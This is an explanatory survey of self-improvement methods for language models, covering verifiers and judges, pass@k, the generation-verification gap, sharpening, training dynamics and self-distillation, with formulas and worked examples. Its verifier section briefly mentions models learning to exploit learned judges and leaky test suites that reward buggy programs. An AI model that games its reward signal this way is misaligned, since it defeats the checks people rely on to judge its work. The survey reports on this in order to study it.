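# The limits of self-improvement in language models, method by method

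## What self-improvement is and where its signal comes from

Self-improvement in language models means improving a model with material that the model, or a copy of it, produced. This material may be answers, judgements of answers, practice problems, notes or the results of experiments. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a process that runs without people labelling or correcting data along the way, and in which each round builds on the results of the last. The process may use outside tools, such as a program that checks answers. Researchers are interested in self-improvement because training data written by experts is expensive and hard to scale, and because human feedback may carry too little information to improve a model further once it approaches human level in a field.

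Decades before language models, I. J. Good argued that a self-improving machine could set off an "intelligence explosion". Most present work is more modest. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them improve a system against a fixed outside standard, while very few also let the system rewrite that standard. In every case, "better" has a meaning only once somebody has chosen how to measure it. The signal is the information that tells a training or search process which of two outputs is better, and much of this subject depends on where that information comes from.

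### How a model produces text and how training changes it

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, as Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

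P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The software answers a question by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. Because the draws are random, asking the same question ten times can produce ten different answers. A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. Suppose a small model is asked for 37 × 48 and gives the right answer, 1,776, in 30 samples out of 100 and various wrong answers in the rest. Self-improvement needs this variation because a signal can only be used to choose between answers if they differ.

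Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a further set of texts. It adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the model's probabilities, so that those texts become more likely. Reinforcement learning needs no texts to copy. The model produces an output y to a question x, some procedure gives the output a reward r, and the update changes the weights in proportion to

(r − b) · ∇ log P(y | x)

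where the gradient ∇ log P(y | x) is the direction that makes y more likely and b is a baseline, often the average reward of several outputs to the same question. Outputs that beat the baseline become likelier and the others less likely. If three of ten answers to 37 × 48 are right and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the baseline is 0.3, so each right answer gets a push of +0.7 and each wrong one a push of −0.3. If all ten are wrong, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

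### The common loop

Nearly every method in this field runs some version of the same loop:

1. The model produces several candidate outputs for a task.
2. A signal scores them.
3. The loop keeps the candidates with good scores, or gives them more weight.
4. Training moves the model towards those candidates, or the system saves them in a store that it can consult later.
5. The loop starts again with the changed model or the larger store.

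When the loop ends in training, *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that filtering and reinforcement learning are two forms of one operation. Both aim at a new distribution in which each output's probability is proportional to its old probability times a weight that depends on its score. Filtering uses a weight of 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the current model uses exp(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. For 37 × 48, perfect filtering would make the model always answer 1,776 after one round. The exponential weight with β = 1 would raise the share of right answers from 30% to 54% in the first round, then to 76% and 90%. The generation-verification gap is the paper's term for the gain in average quality from this reweighting.

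Multiplying a probability of zero by a weight still gives zero, so in theory the loop only redistributes probability among outputs the model already produces. In practice, an update on one problem also changes the model's behaviour on others, and training on easy problems might in principle bring hard ones within reach. Song and colleagues allow for that possibility, but where their fine-tuned models did better than predicted from reweighting alone, they attributed the difference to things like learning the answer format a benchmark expects.

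The six main families of method would treat 37 × 48 as follows.

- Self-distillation puts the worked solution into the prompt of one copy of the model and trains another copy, which gets only the question, to match its token probabilities.
- Bootstrapped reasoning samples many step-by-step workings, keeps those that end in 1,776 and fine-tunes the model on them.
- Preference-based fine-tuning has a judge compare two workings and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.
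- An external knowledge base leaves the weights alone and stores a note, perhaps "multiply by 50, then subtract twice the other number", for the next problem of the kind.
- Self-play has the model pose 37 × 48 in the role of proposer and answer it in the role of solver, and rewards the proposer for problems at the edge of what the solver can do.
- Automated research works on the procedure instead of the sum: the system writes programs for multiplying numbers, tests and times them, and builds on the fastest correct one.

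### Verifiers, judges and the ranking of signals

A verifier is a mechanical check of an output, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a comparison with a known answer. A judge is a person or a model that scores outputs by opinion and can be wrong. Chen, Wang and Qu draw the line more strictly and reserve "verifier" for checks that come with a guarantee of soundness, which a test suite does not have. Their survey, from July 2026, ranks signals from most to least reliable:

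1. Formal proof checking, which never accepts an invalid proof.
2. Program execution and tests, which are reliable but incomplete, because a wrong program can pass every test that somebody thought to write.
3. Learned judges, which can be no better than their own competence and which a model in training can learn to exploit.
4. The model's own confidence or agreement with itself, the cheapest signal and the easiest to game.

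Chen, Wang and Qu list only models at the level of judges, but human raters belong there too, because they also score by opinion. Across the survey, methods with higher-ranked signals show stronger gains. The three call this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law", and they are right to be cautious, because the tasks differ as well as the signals. Proof checkers exist for mathematics and code, while judges are used for essays and research ideas, so some of the pattern may come from the tasks rather than the signals.

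A comparison on a single task avoids that problem. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested versions of Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 hand-written programming problems. One version solved 37.7% of them with a single sample. When the researchers drew 100 samples per problem and picked the one to which the model itself gave the highest average log-probability per token, the figure rose to 44.5%. When they picked a sample that passed the tests, it rose to 77.5%. The model's confidence thus recovered about a sixth of the gain available from the same samples. (The comparison flatters the tests, because the same tests decided whether a problem counted as solved.)

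Those problems had an average of 7.7 tests each, so a program with bugs could still pass. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies training with test suites that accept some wrong programs. In one run, close to half of the reward given to wrong programs went to ones with real bugs, even though the overall comparison on held-out problems stayed within a margin the researchers had fixed in advance.

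A judge model can also miss more errors when it grades a stronger model, whose mistakes are more plausible. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) gave one fixed judge other models' solutions to school mathematics problems, without the correct answers. The judge accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. In a training loop with the same judge, the error rate implied by its verdicts stayed near 3% in every round, while the true rate moved between 14% and 32%. These are single runs, so the exact rates in each round may not repeat, but the gap is too wide to be noise. A stronger judge missed far fewer errors on harder problems, but it also rejected some correct solutions, since it rejected 46% of all solutions when only 39% were wrong.

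### Three reference points for a ceiling

A method's ceiling is the level at which more rounds bring no further gain, and it is specific to the model, task and signal. Researchers compare ceilings with three things: what the base model (the model before the method starts) could already do given many tries, what the signal can distinguish, and what the best people can do. Claims about whether self-improvement is limited often switch between these comparisons.

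The usual measure for the base model is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The main Codex model solved 28.8% of its problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. To estimate pass@k, Chen, Tworek and colleagues draw n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and average this quantity over the problems:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

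Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of k-sized groups of samples that contain no correct answer. With four samples, one of them correct, and k = 2, there are six possible pairs. Three of these pairs miss the correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.44 for the same case and is too low on average. For example, a model that is right half the time has a true pass@2 of 0.75. If we estimate this from two samples, there is a 1/4 chance that neither is right, a 1/2 chance that exactly one is, and a 1/4 chance that both are. The obvious formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1 for these outcomes, which averages to 0.625. The estimator from the Codex work gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages to the correct 0.75.

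*The Flexibility Trap* (2026) gives the standard reason for using pass@k as a limit, which is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen a correct line of reasoning that the model samples at least once. But the measured limit of what a base model can already do depends on the number of tries, the temperature and the tools available. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries has only a 23% chance of being solved in 256. Raising the temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps when k is large. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) extends pass@k to agents, models that can call tools, by also counting the rounds of interaction. On one class of comparison questions, a base model reached 6% in 64 tries with no interaction and 84% in 64 tries with a single round.

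A rise in one-try accuracy may mean only that a system finds sooner what it would have found anyway. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, separates the speed of a search from the range of programs it can find, using an experiment with small logic programs and no neural network. A search that learned from counterexamples needed about 10 checks on average to find the right program, compared with 1,094 for blind search, but both could reach the same 2,187 targets. Only 81 targets were reachable under a stricter rule about which parts of a program the search could edit, and no improvement in the search could have raised that number.

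For the signal, a convenient measure of discriminating power is Youden's index J, the share of right answers that the signal accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the probability p of a wrong answer to a given question changes during a common form of reinforcement learning:

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is negative they take over, and at zero the model drifts. When Rad and colleagues corrupted the rewards of a small code-writing model on purpose, its accuracy rose or fell as the sign of J predicted. The equation also contains the limit from the base model: at p = 1, where every sample is wrong, the right-hand side is zero however good the signal.

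On this account, a noisy signal only slows training, as long as J stays above zero. If the judge in the school mathematics experiment also accepted 90% of correct solutions (a figure assumed for illustration), its J would fall from 0.78 to 0.35 as the models it judged grew larger, but training would still end in the same place. This holds only if the judge's errors are roughly random. If the judge always accepts a particular mistake, that mistake earns the same reward as the right answer, and more training won't make the model favor the right answer.

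Human performance is a separate threshold, and a system can pass it without passing the others. FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an automatic scorer of programs, improved on the best known bounds for the cap set problem in mathematics while the model's weights stayed fixed. It needed a great many tries and a reliable score. A model can also surpass its starting point without surpassing people. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports trained models that solve benchmark problems which their base models failed in all 256 tries, but problems of this kind already have known answers.

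A proof checker will accept a proof that no person has found, so the limit it sets is far above human level, but a model too weak to ever sample a valid proof gains nothing from it. The limit set by human judges is less clear. People can often recognise a better answer than they could have written, so their approval can help a model somewhat surpass them, until its only remaining mistakes are ones they do not notice.

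## How a model can gain from judging its own outputs

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, scores its own answers and then trains on the one with the highest score. Nothing from outside enters this loop, so it isn't obvious why the model should get better. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes the objection precise. Let W be some facts about the world, M the model's weights, and M′ the weights after any amount of sampling, self-scoring and retraining. If W influences M′ only through M, then

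I(W; M′) ≤ I(W; M)

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If the weights hold no trace of last night's lottery numbers, the model cannot recover them by questioning itself.

### Why computation can help

Mutual information doesn't account for the computation needed to use information. An observer with unlimited computing power has no uncertainty about 37 × 48, because the answer follows from the question. The theorem therefore sets no limit on how much better a model can become at arithmetic, though it does rule out learning facts that don't follow from what the model already has, such as winning lottery numbers.

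Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the gain from self-improvement is computational, in that it makes it easier to access knowledge a model may already hold but that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. They start from the common observation that language models are often better at recognising a correct response than at producing one. A possible reason is that a model builds a response one token at a time, which makes the best whole response hard to find. Suppose an answer begins with token A with probability 0.6 and with token B with probability 0.4. After A, the model splits its probability evenly over three endings, so each full answer starting with A has probability 0.2. After B, one ending takes 90%, so that answer has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, starts with A and misses the most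 likely answer. Drawing ten samples and choosing the one with the highest total probability would find it 99% of the time.

A model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means no known method is always fast. Huang and colleagues also prove that greedy decoding always finds the most likely response once its probability is above one half. If training can raise the probability above that level, greedy decoding can replace the search.

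*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) instead changes the definition of information. It defines epiplexity as the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer. By this measure, computation on existing data can create information. The original theorem still holds for its own measure, and a model still cannot work out the lottery numbers.

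### The generation-verification gap

All this helps only if the model's scores favor better answers than it gives on average. The generation-verification gap measures whether they do. Song and colleagues write J(f) for the average quality of the outputs of a generator f (this J has nothing to do with Youden's index). A second model g scores the outputs, and f[w_g] is the distribution that results from reweighting them by those scores with a weight function w. The gap is

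gap(f, g) = J(f[w_g]) − J(f)

and in self-improvement f and g are the same model.

Their example is a word problem about a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The generator gives five answers, three right ($10) and two wrong ($6 and $8), so its accuracy is 60%. The judge accepts two of the right answers and the $8 one, and rejects the other two. Although it misjudges two of the five answers, two of the three it accepts are right, so filtering raises accuracy to 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

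A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, however good its judge. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest gain possible on that prompt. In the example, the largest possible gain is 40 points, so the relative gap is 16.7%.

For a judge that only accepts or rejects, a little algebra gives the gap on a single question. If p is the generator's accuracy, r the share of right answers that the judge accepts and s the share of wrong ones that it accepts, then

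gap = p(1 − p)(r − s) / (pr + (1 − p)s)

The factor r − s is Youden's index. With p = 0.6, r = 2/3 and s = 1/2, the formula gives the same 6.7 points. The gap is zero if all answers are right or all are wrong, so Song and colleagues make varied outputs their first condition for self-improvement. It is also zero if the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so they require informative verification too. They also require a faithful update, meaning the retrained model must reproduce the filtered distribution. If the retrained model's quality is at most ε below that distribution's, the model improves by at least the gap minus ε.

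### What the gap looks like in base models

To measure the gap, Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per prompt from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had a model judge each answer once. They used base models, here meaning models fresh from pre-training, because later training might already include some self-improvement. In one kind of judging, the score was the probability the judge gave to "Correct" over "Incorrect". In another, the judge wrote out its reasoning and then gave either a mark from 1 to 10 or a yes/no verdict. They also ran knockout tournaments in which the judge compared answers in pairs.

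The main benchmarks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition-style problems. They also used Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, and 288 sudoku puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid. The results for the Qwen-2 family, in percent or percentage points, show most of the pattern:

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 26.2 | 48.8 | 76.4 | 81.7 |
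| GSM8K gap (marks out of 10) | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K relative gap | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.7 | 14.3 |
| Natural Questions accuracy | 6.5 | 13.9 | 29.1 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions gap | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku accuracy | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| Sudoku gap | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

On GSM8K, the absolute gap shows no trend with model size, but the relative gap grows roughly with the logarithm of pre-training compute. Larger models make fewer mistakes, and judging their own outputs removes a larger share of them.

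Song and colleagues conclude that the smallest models cannot improve themselves. The results for Qwen-1.5 0.5B support this, since its gap was negative or close to zero with every kind of judging. Qwen-2 0.5B fits the conclusion less well, because it gained up to 4.6 points when the score was the probability of "Correct". The reported gaps are also slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the acceptance thresholds that worked best, which requires knowing the true answers.

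The gap widens with a better judge and narrows with a better generator, because a better generator's errors are harder to spot. When Qwen-2 72B graded the 0.5B model's answers, filtering raised the score by 21.6 points. With the roles reversed, filtering lowered the score by 3.1 points.

The trivia and sudoku results are roughly consistent with the limit set by the data-processing inequality. A model that never learned who won a particular match has little to check an answer against, and self-judging generally works poorly for factual recall. Sudoku should suit it better, because solving large puzzles is NP-hard but checking a filled grid is quick. Filtering raised the sudoku accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8%, but almost every other model gained nothing, including some with 70 billion parameters. A task that is easy to check in theory may still be hard for a given model to check.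 Song and colleagues suggest that pre-training data contain many worked examples of checking mathematics and few of checking sudoku, though they did not test this explanation.

### Why repeated rounds stop helping

One round of filtering and fine-tuning produces a better generator, and the process can then be repeated. Song and colleagues did this with Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, using yes/no judgements with written reasoning. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and larger models did not keep improving for longer. On MATH, this took about four rounds. When the score was the probability of "Correct", a single round removed nearly the whole gap.

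They also tracked pass@k, for k up to 128. It rose from round to round at small k, as it should if the model is improving, but fell at large k, so the model was losing correct answers it had once produced occasionally. Model collapse, the wider loss of rare content through repeated training on model outputs, has a similar symptom.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the 7B model's own judgements with the true answers, and the fall in pass@k disappeared. When they used the 72B model's judgements instead, pass@k at large k still fell. Retraining a model on its own outputs therefore doesn't have to destroy variety, at least over three rounds. The fall seems to come from questions on which the judge keeps accepting the same wrong answer. Training makes that answer more common and the correct one, already rare, even rarer.

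Combining judging methods that have different errors is a partial remedy. For Qwen-1.5 7B, scores from different methods correlated only weakly (between 0.18 and 0.39), and keeping only answers that passed several methods usually widened the gap.

### Newer models and trained judges

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and most had no training in long step-by-step reasoning. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models, including newer ones trained to reason, on nine benchmarks. They measured how much more often an accepted answer is right than an average one, a quantity close to the generation-verification gap.

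Older families such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 still gained from judging their own answers. The stronger Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models gained almost nothing, so the finding that the gap grows with scale does not hold for them. Song and colleagues had already seen a hint of this when two of the three chat and instruction-tuned model families they tried showed no such growth.

Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models already check their work before they answer. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek-R1, compared with 1–2% from the older families. The explanation is plausible, but counting phrases can't establish it. The models also tended to accept wrong answers that resembled their own reasoning. Reasoning training made this bias worse, and the bias would also shrink the gap.

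The same models were useful judges of answers from other model families. Among pairs of models from different families, checking helped more when the two models' solutions were less similar. As in the earlier results, mathematics, logic puzzles and sudoku gained more from checking than questions that depend on knowledge did.

The trivia result needs a qualification, because a model can be better at recognising facts than at recalling them, at least when it has half learned them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts and found that each learned to recognise a fact before it could recall it. Commercial models showed the same pattern on thinly documented events. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones.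 Davidson and colleagues did not test whether filtering a model's own guesses would exploit this gap, and a model's own wrong guess may be harder to reject than an altered score.

The judge can also improve with training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) alternates between training a model to solve problems and training it to check its solutions. This raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model across six benchmarks from 20.2% to 22.7%. On the hardest problems, from the AIME mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 0.8% to 4.2%, or about one more problem solved in every thirty.

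### Sharpening and coverage

Measurements of the gap show whether a round helps, but they don't show how many samples it takes. For that, Huang and colleagues study the simplest possible score, the log-probability that the base model itself gives to a whole response:

r_self(y | x) = log π_base(y | x)

Here π_base(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. In the paper, sharpening means moving a model's probability towards the responses with the highest self-reward. A fully sharpened model always gives the response that is most likely under π_base.

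One way to sharpen a model is best-of-N sampling followed by fine-tuning. The procedure draws N responses to each prompt, keeps the one to which the base model gives the highest probability, and trains on those. Another is reinforcement learning on r_self with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the base model. Its ideal result has a simple form:

π_β(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) is about distributions of this kind, in which every probability goes up to some power.

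With β = 1, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Take the model from the introduction that answers 37 × 48 correctly 30% of the time, and treat each answer as a single response. If the most common wrong answer has a probability of 20% and the other wrong answers have 1% each, squaring raises the right answer to 67%. If the most common wrong answer has 40% instead, squaring raises it to 63% and the right answer to only 36%. As β shrinks toward 0, that wrong answer's probability approaches 100%. Sharpening therefore depends on the model's most likely answer being a good one.

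It also needs coverage, because a loop cannot select a response that never appears among its samples. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient

C = E[1 / π_base(y*(x) | x)]

where y*(x) is the likeliest response to x and the average runs over prompts. A response with probability 1/1,000 takes a thousand draws on average to appear once. Because C averages these waiting times, a few difficult prompts can dominate it. If half the prompts have a best response of probability 1/2 and the other half one of 1/100, C is 51.

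The lower bound says that, for some classes of models, any method that works only by drawing responses and reading off their probabilities needs at least about

C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)))

samples. Here |Π| is the number of models in the class, and ε is the share of prompts on which the method may fail to give the best response more than half the probability. Best-of-N with fine-tuning comes within logarithmic factors of this bound, so no method of the same kind can do much better in the worst case. A version that decides prompt by prompt how many samples to draw replaces ε² with ε, which saves a factor of about 100 when ε is 1%.

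Deliberate exploration can avoid the dependence on C. Huang and colleagues analyse a form of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for trying uncertain responses. If the class of models has enough structure, learning about one response gives information about others, so the learner doesn't have to wait for the best one to turn up by chance. In their example, log-probabilities depend (up to rescaling) on d known features of the prompt and response. Best-of-N can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with d, while the exploring method needs only polynomially many. The proof assumes a clear margin between the best response and the runner-up, and it counts samples, not running time. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies the same kind of model and shows that efficient computation still requires coverage. Under further assumptions,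 exploring over several turns can weaken this requirement from coverage of whole responses to coverage of single tokens. Neither result covers a full-sized language model.

Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per prompt from each of seven models and picked the response with the highest log-probability. This beat a single random sample for every pairing of model and task, but beat greedy decoding for only some of them. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples. More samples sometimes made results worse, because short responses have higher total probability and leave out useful reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by the response's length, or picking the most common final answer instead, generally gave larger gains.

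Fine-tuning on the selected responses made part of the gain permanent. Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH relative to greedy decoding, by 12% on a set of logic questions and by 2% on GSM8K. These figures are somewhat favorable because the researchers trained only the pairings that had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

### How the gap closes during training

Neither the gap nor the coverage bound describes the path from the first round to the plateau. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model it with two linked equations. They track U_s, the average negative log-probability of a sampled answer, and U_v, the same quantity for the answer that the model selects from 16 candidates. They call these the solver's and the verifier's uncertainty, and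 lower values are better. The difference G = U_s − U_v drives both:

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Time t counts passes through the training data, k and b are constants, and α is larger than β because the solver improves faster than the verifier. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that G shrinks exponentially towards b/k at rate k(α − β). The solver's uncertainty levels off at

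U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − α/(α − β) · (G(0) − b/k)

Suppose that U_s starts at 1.0 and U_v at 0.7, with α = 3β and b = 0. The solver ends at 1.0 − 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, which is better than the verifier was at the start. This is possible because the verifier also improves, from 0.7 to 0.55, as selecting from a better pool gives better picks. With a starting gap of 0.2 instead of 0.3, the solver would stop at 0.7.

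Sun and colleagues assumed the equations by analogy with potential energy in physics, rather than deriving them from how neural networks learn, and checked them against small Phi and Llama models over ten passes. The curves fitted well, with R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9, but this is a weak test because an exponential with free constants will fit almost any curve that flattens out. A stronger test would be to fit the equations to the first few passes and predict the rest.

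A model can also become less accurate as its uncertainty falls. This happened to Phi-3.5-mini on MATH after several passes, although in most runs lower uncertainty went with higher accuracy. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model had converged on confident wrong answers, the same failure that Song and colleagues found to be the cause of the loss of variety.

The framework is consistent with the results on reasoning models. Sun and colleagues compared three versions of a one-billion-parameter model, taken from different stages of training. The version with the least prior training had the largest starting gap and improved fastest, with a fitted α of 146. The version that had already been through reinforcement learning had a fitted α of 16 and little left to gain.

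Outside data enters the equations through the verifier. If a share η of the outside data arrives in a given pass, U_v is divided by 1 + γη, where γ is positive if the outside answers are better than the model's own picks. This widens the gap, which lowers the solver's final uncertainty. To a first approximation, the end point depends only on the total amount of outside data, not on when it arrives.

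To test this, Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. They added these either all in the first pass, evenly throughout, or all in the eighth pass. Accuracy on the training questions, in percent, came out as follows:

| | Start | Own answers only | Outside answers early | Outside answers late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 30.3 | 45.1 | 46.3 | 45.8 |
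| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 73.4 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 36.0 | 49.2 | 53.5 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 63.1 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 87.2 |

DeepSeek-V3's answers helped on MATH, where it scored 60%, well above either small model. On GSM8K it scored 91%, barely more than the small models scored on their own, and its answers made no difference to one and slightly hurt the other. Timing mattered little in three of the four cases. But for Llama on MATH, adding the answers early raised the score by 4.3 points and adding them late by only 2.1, so the claim that timing is unimportant is only roughly true.

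## Self-distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the token probabilities of another, the teacher. Fine-tuning on a text gives the student only the token that came next, while a teacher's probabilities also contain information about how good the alternatives were. The usual measure of mismatch at a token is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

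where the sum runs over all possible next tokens v. It is zero when p and q agree. In the classical version the student learns from a fixed set of texts. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, describe the drawback: once the student writes its own text, it reaches partial answers that it never met in training, and its errors compound. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answer and the teacher supply probabilities at every token of it.

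The teacher in distillation is normally a larger model than the student, but in self-distillation they are the same model or separate models of the same design. Exact copies given the same prompt would make the same prediction for every token, so the student would learn nothing. The teacher's output therefore has to differ from the student's in some way.

### Repeated distillation on fixed labels

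Self-distillation began with ordinary prediction problems. Researchers train a model on labelled data, replace the labels with the model's predictions, train a fresh copy on those predictions, and repeat. The copy often does better on new data, although the process adds no new information about the task.

*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) explains the effect of repeated self-distillation on models that fit a curve under a penalty on complexity. Each round leaves the model fewer basis functions from which to build its solution. The first few rounds can reduce overfitting, but further rounds lead to underfitting and worse performance.

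Ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, gives a simplified example of how repeated self-distillation can remove both noise and real patterns. Each fit keeps a fixed share of every pattern in the labels, and the share is larger for patterns with strong support in the data. Suppose it is 90% for a strong pattern and 50% for a weak one that is mostly noise. After three rounds, the model retains 73% of the strong pattern and 12.5% of the weak one. After ten, it has lost nearly all of the weak pattern, but also almost two thirds of the strong one.

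The gain before that point can be large. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) proved in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* that, for linear regression with d input variables, several rounds can cut the excess risk (the error above the lowest achievable) by a factor of up to d compared with a single round. On standard regression datasets, the error fell by up to 47%. The later rounds only filter the signal already in the original labels.

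### Training on altered samples

A language model can also train on its own answers without any labels. Plain samples would not help, because the average gradient over a model's own unaltered samples is exactly zero:

E[∇ log π(y | x)] = 0, for y drawn from π(· | x)

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, therefore changed how they sampled from the model. They drew one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, usually at a raised temperature and with truncation, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens at each step. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs, then fine-tuned the model on the rest without running any of the programs or checking whether they were correct.

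All six models they tried improved on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems from early 2025. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@5 before | pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
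| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |

The researchers searched for good settings on this same benchmark, which may flatter the figures somewhat, but the 30B instruct model also gained 8.5 points on an older set of 374 problems. In the four Qwen models pass@5 rose more than pass@1, so the method did more than sharpen the model around its favorite answer. (The losses of variety in the experiments of Song and colleagues appeared at much larger k, though.)

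Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a lock, only one token is right, but many wrong ones share a little probability. At a fork, several tokens would start a good solution. Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 90%, three good tokens at a fork have 40%, 30% and 20%, and at both positions 100 bad tokens have 0.1% each. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities before rescaling. This raises the right token at the lock to almost 100%, but it also raises the leading token at the fork to 55%. Doubling the temperature takes square roots, which makes the good tokens at the fork more equally likely but leaves the right token at the lock with only 23%. Doubling the temperature and keeping only the three most likely tokens gives the right token at the lock 94% and the good tokens at the fork 39%, 34% and 27%.

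Fine-tuning on such samples builds this change into the weights. Zhang and colleagues show that, up to a constant, the training loss at each position splits into three parts:

−log K + (1 − T) · H + T · KL

K is the probability that the model gives to the tokens that survive truncation, T is the sampling temperature, and H measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over those tokens. The first term removes the tail of bad tokens. When T is above 1, the second term rewards an even spread, and the KL term keeps the model's distribution over the surviving tokens close to the original model's.

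Changing the sampling temperature without training had little effect. When Zhang and colleagues varied it for the original 30B instruct model, accuracy stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. They argue that training and sampling complement each other, because once training has made unlikely tokens even less likely, a higher temperature at test time can spread probability over the good options. They tested only standard sampling rules, which apply one temperature and one truncation, so a rule that applies each twice might recover part of the gain without training.

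Correct programs in the training data seem to contribute little to the improvement. In one run, the researchers sampled at temperature 2 without truncation, and about 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code. Training on this set of outputs still raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1%. The training signal comes from the model's own ranking of tokens and the researchers' choice of settings. It can help the model complete good programs that errors at locks used to spoil, but it contains no information about which algorithm solves a problem.

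### Teachers with privileged information

In the most studied form, the teacher is a copy of the model with extra material z in its prompt, such as a reference solution or an error message. Researchers call z privileged information because the student never gets it. The student writes an answer y to the question x, and training reduces

L = E_y [ Σ_t D( π(· | x, y_{<t}), π̄(· | x, z, y_{<t}) ) ]

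Here y_{<t} is the answer before token t, D is a divergence such as KL (in either order), and the bar marks the teacher, which the update holds fixed. Otherwise, training could also reduce D by making the teacher ignore z.

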